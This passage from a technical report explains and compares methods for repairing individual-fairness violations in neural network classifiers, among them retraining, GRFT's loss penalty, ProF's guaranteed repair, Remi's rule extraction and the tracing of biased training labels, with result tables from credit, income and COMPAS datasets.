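These drawbacks are modest for a guarantee that covers every input. A more elaborate repair may be worthwhile if it preserves more accuracy, or if the developer wants a single network that runs only once per prediction. It may also help with the relaxed same-label requirement, which a model can violate without using the protected attribute. Photographs and text have no column to remove, and averaging over edited versions is only as reliable as the editing.

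### Retraining on the violations

The developers of the search tools ADF and EIDIG proposed using the violations they found as extra training data. As *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Search the network for discriminatory instances.
2. Pick 5% of them at random.
3. Give each one a label by majority vote, a method that combines the answers of several classifiers and keeps the most common one.
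4. Add these examples to the original training data and train the network again.

The vote is necessary because the examples have no true outcome, but classifiers that learned from the same biased records may agree on a biased answer. The procedure can also add only one member of a pair, in which case the network learns a label for that member and nothing directly about the other.

*Concolic Testing* checked a Census Income network before and after such retraining, with race, age and sex all protected. The researchers estimated the violation rate from a sample of the dataset, then used PyFair to look for a violating pair anywhere in the input space.

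| Network | Sampled violation rate | Violating pair found? | PyFair's search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | yes | 8.5 hours |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | yes | 6.8 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients updated every five steps | 1.00% | yes | 4.4 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients never updated | 1.24% | yes | 6.1 hours |

Retraining made violations much rarer in the sample, but every retrained network still had at least one. The search times don't indicate how many violations remain, since PyFair took longest on the network with the highest violation rate.

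### Penalising the difference directly

Quan and colleagues, who built the search tool GRFT, also proposed a repair that needs no search. During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures prediction errors. They add a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × sum of output differences.

For each training record, the method runs the network on every version that differs only in protected attributes and adds up how far the outputs are from the original's. This sum is a penalty, and λ sets how much it counts compared with prediction errors. Quan and colleagues set λ to 1. In the small loan network from the start of this report, the applicant with $40,000 of income scored 0.73 as green and 0.60 as purple, a difference of 0.13. The applicant with $60,000 scored 0.88 either way and would add nothing to the penalty.

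They compared several repairs by running GRFT on each repaired network with the same settings. The table gives averages over five datasets.

| Network | Discriminatory instances found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 305,820 | 80.4% |
| Retrained on violations that EIDIG found | 147,134 | 79.9% |
| Trained on altered copies of each record | 7,217 | 79.1% |
| Trained with the added penalty | 2,851 | 79.8% |

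Retraining on violations reduced the number found by only about half. Training on altered copies reduced it far more, probably because the copies cover every training record. The added penalty reduced it further on both datasets. On Bank Marketing, the number fell from 7,931 with altered copies to 400 with the penalty, but on German Credit it fell only from 14,773 to 12,471.

A penalty on outputs reduces the shift in score but cannot guarantee equal labels, because any remaining shift can change the label of an applicant near the decision boundary. It also penalizes a difference of 0.1 equally whether the scores are near the boundary or far from it, and it applies only to the training records.

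Changes made after a repair can undo part of it. Developers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on a phone or other small device. Quan and colleagues did this to the networks trained on altered copies. On German Credit with age protected, GRFT found 16,572 discriminatory instances before quantisation and 62,142 after. The number changed much less for most Census Income networks. Because the effect varies, a developer would have to test the version that people will use.

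### Repair with a guarantee

Ma and colleagues designed ProF to guarantee equal labels around a chosen set of records. It treats a network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an applicant into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns a weighted sum of the features into a label. Starting from a trained network and 100 training records, ProF works as follows:

1. For each record, calculate an interval for every feature that covers all similar inputs. These are the versions with other protected values and, under the relaxed requirement, small changes in a non-protected attribute.
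2. Adjust the earlier layers in 200 small steps to make these intervals narrower. Each step also takes account of prediction errors on 100 to 500 training records, to preserve accuracy. If every interval shrank to a single point, all versions of an applicant would have the same features and so the same label.
3. Calculate tighter bounds on the features, using formulas that keep track of how each feature depends on the inputs.
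4. Find the smallest change to the last layer that puts the output on one side of the decision threshold for all inputs similar to each record.

The example network from the section on proofs shows why the third step matters. The network computes y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ and gives the positive label if y is at least 0. With simple intervals, both neurons can reach 14 at once, so the repair must weaken both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep y from going negative. The formulas show that h₁ + h₂ is at most 19.6, so about −0.051 is enough. The true maximum of the sum is 16, for which −0.0625 would be enough. Looser bounds therefore require larger changes to the network, and in the experiments they led to lower accuracy.

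The last step is hard because it multiplies two unknowns, the change in each weight and the value of each feature. ProF avoids this by using duality, a standard result about linear problems. The lowest value of a weighted sum over a region with straight edges equals the highest value in a partner problem, where the two unknowns no longer multiply each other. For each record, the solver also has a yes-or-no variable that sets whether all versions of the record get the positive or the negative label. The solver chooses the labels that allow the smallest total change in the weights. This step doesn't use the true outcomes, so an applicant's new label could be wrong.

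Ma and colleagues compared repair methods on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They gave each method only a small part of the training data, which matches the situation of a developer who has bought a model from someone else. One of the methods, CARE, looks for the neurons that cause discrimination and adjusts their weights.

| Repair | Violation rate, full dataset | Violation rate, random inputs | Average loss of accuracy |
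|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.56% | 4.79% | |
| Altered copies | 4.13% | 1.90% | 1.8 points |
| CARE | 4.54% | 3.49% | 2.4 points |
| GRFT's penalty | 3.02% | 1.31% | 3.3 points |
| ProF | 0.43% | 0.33% | 2.3 points |

ProF reduced the average violation rate by 95.93% on the full datasets and by 93.16% on inputs drawn from the whole input space. GRFT's penalty, the next best method, reduced it by 71.44% and 72.67%. The full-dataset figures depend heavily on COMPAS with age protected, where the original networks had a violation rate of 44.86%. If we average the reductions in all nine cases with equal weight, ProF's average is 89% and GRFT's is 78%. On Census Income with race protected, GRFT's penalty left fewer violations in the dataset than ProF did.

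ProF's guarantee covers the 100 chosen records and the inputs similar to them, and no repaired network had a violation there. Elsewhere the improvement was measured but is not guaranteed, and 1.48% of Census Income records were still discriminatory instances with respect to race. Four search tools also found, on average, 84% to 95% fewer discriminatory instances in the repaired networks than in the originals. The other repairs sometimes increased the number found. On German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, NeuronFair found almost six times as many discriminatory instances after training on altered copies as before it.

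The loss of accuracy varied widely around the average. For age on COMPAS, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.3% with ProF, to 65.4% with CARE and to 63.2% with GRFT's penalty. On German Credit, ProF eliminated every measured violation for both sex and age, and both repaired networks had an accuracy of 69.67%. But 700 of the 1,000 borrowers in this dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would also be right about 70% of the time and have no violations.

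Ma and colleagues did not compare ProF with removal or averaging, either of which would have eliminated strict violations for every input. ProF is easier to justify under the relaxed requirement. In one test, two people in the Census Income data counted as similar if their weekly working hours differed by at most one, whatever their protected attributes. Across six tests of this kind, ProF cut the average violation rate from 6.68% to 0.52% on the datasets and from 7.69% to 0.59% on random inputs. Training on altered copies left rates of about 4.5% on both, probably because the network learns nothing from them about people whose other attributes differ slightly.

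### Tracing where violations come from

A developer who knows which applicants a fault affects can correct the rule behind it instead of adjusting the whole network. *Fairness Invariants* presents Remi, a tool that describes those applicants in readable rules. Remi pairs each applicant with an altered counterpart and records whether the two get the same decision. It then trains a decision tree to predict which applicants will get a different decision from their counterparts, and each branch gives a rule.

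One test used a simple hiring program that considers an applicant's college rank and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed the college's rank minus five. The program does not use ethnicity, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group makes a person's college rank five places worse. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience from the 16th-ranked college is hired, but the same applicant in that group would come from the 21st-ranked college and be rejected.

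Remi found 2,250 such cases among 30,000 applicants, and its 97 rules covered 98% of those cases. One rule covered 301 cases, all involving people who had 12 to 15 years of experience and attended colleges ranked about 15th to 17th. Because college rank changes along with ethnicity, these cases concern something closer to counterfactual fairness.

The rules can also serve as guardrails. When an applicant matches one, the program passes the case to a person instead of deciding it. This cut the hiring program's discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2, and those of neural networks by 40% to 70%. Whether the applicants are better off depends on how fairly the person decides. The rules are more useful for explaining a fault than for blocking it. For the strict requirement, a lender could catch every affected applicant more simply by running the model on all protected values and referring the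 case whenever the labels differ.

The cause may also lie in the training data. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) asked whether a few biased labels could have decided one person's prediction in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*. Their method ranks training examples by how strongly each label would affect the prediction in a linear model and by how similar the neurons each example activates are to those the person's data activates. It then changes the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes.

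On the four larger datasets, changing at most 0.1% of the labels changed the prediction for between 9% and 22% of the people tested. Changing labels chosen at random did so for only 2.5% to 7.5%. On German Credit, changing a single label was enough to change the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The training records identified this way are worth checking, but someone still has to find out whether their labels were biased.

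Kim and colleagues traced individual predictions. A developer could adapt their method to violating pairs by searching for changes to the training labels that would make the model classify both members of a pair the same way. If most of the records the search found were loan applications that a biased officer had refused, correcting the labels would be a better repair than adjusting the network to hide their effect.
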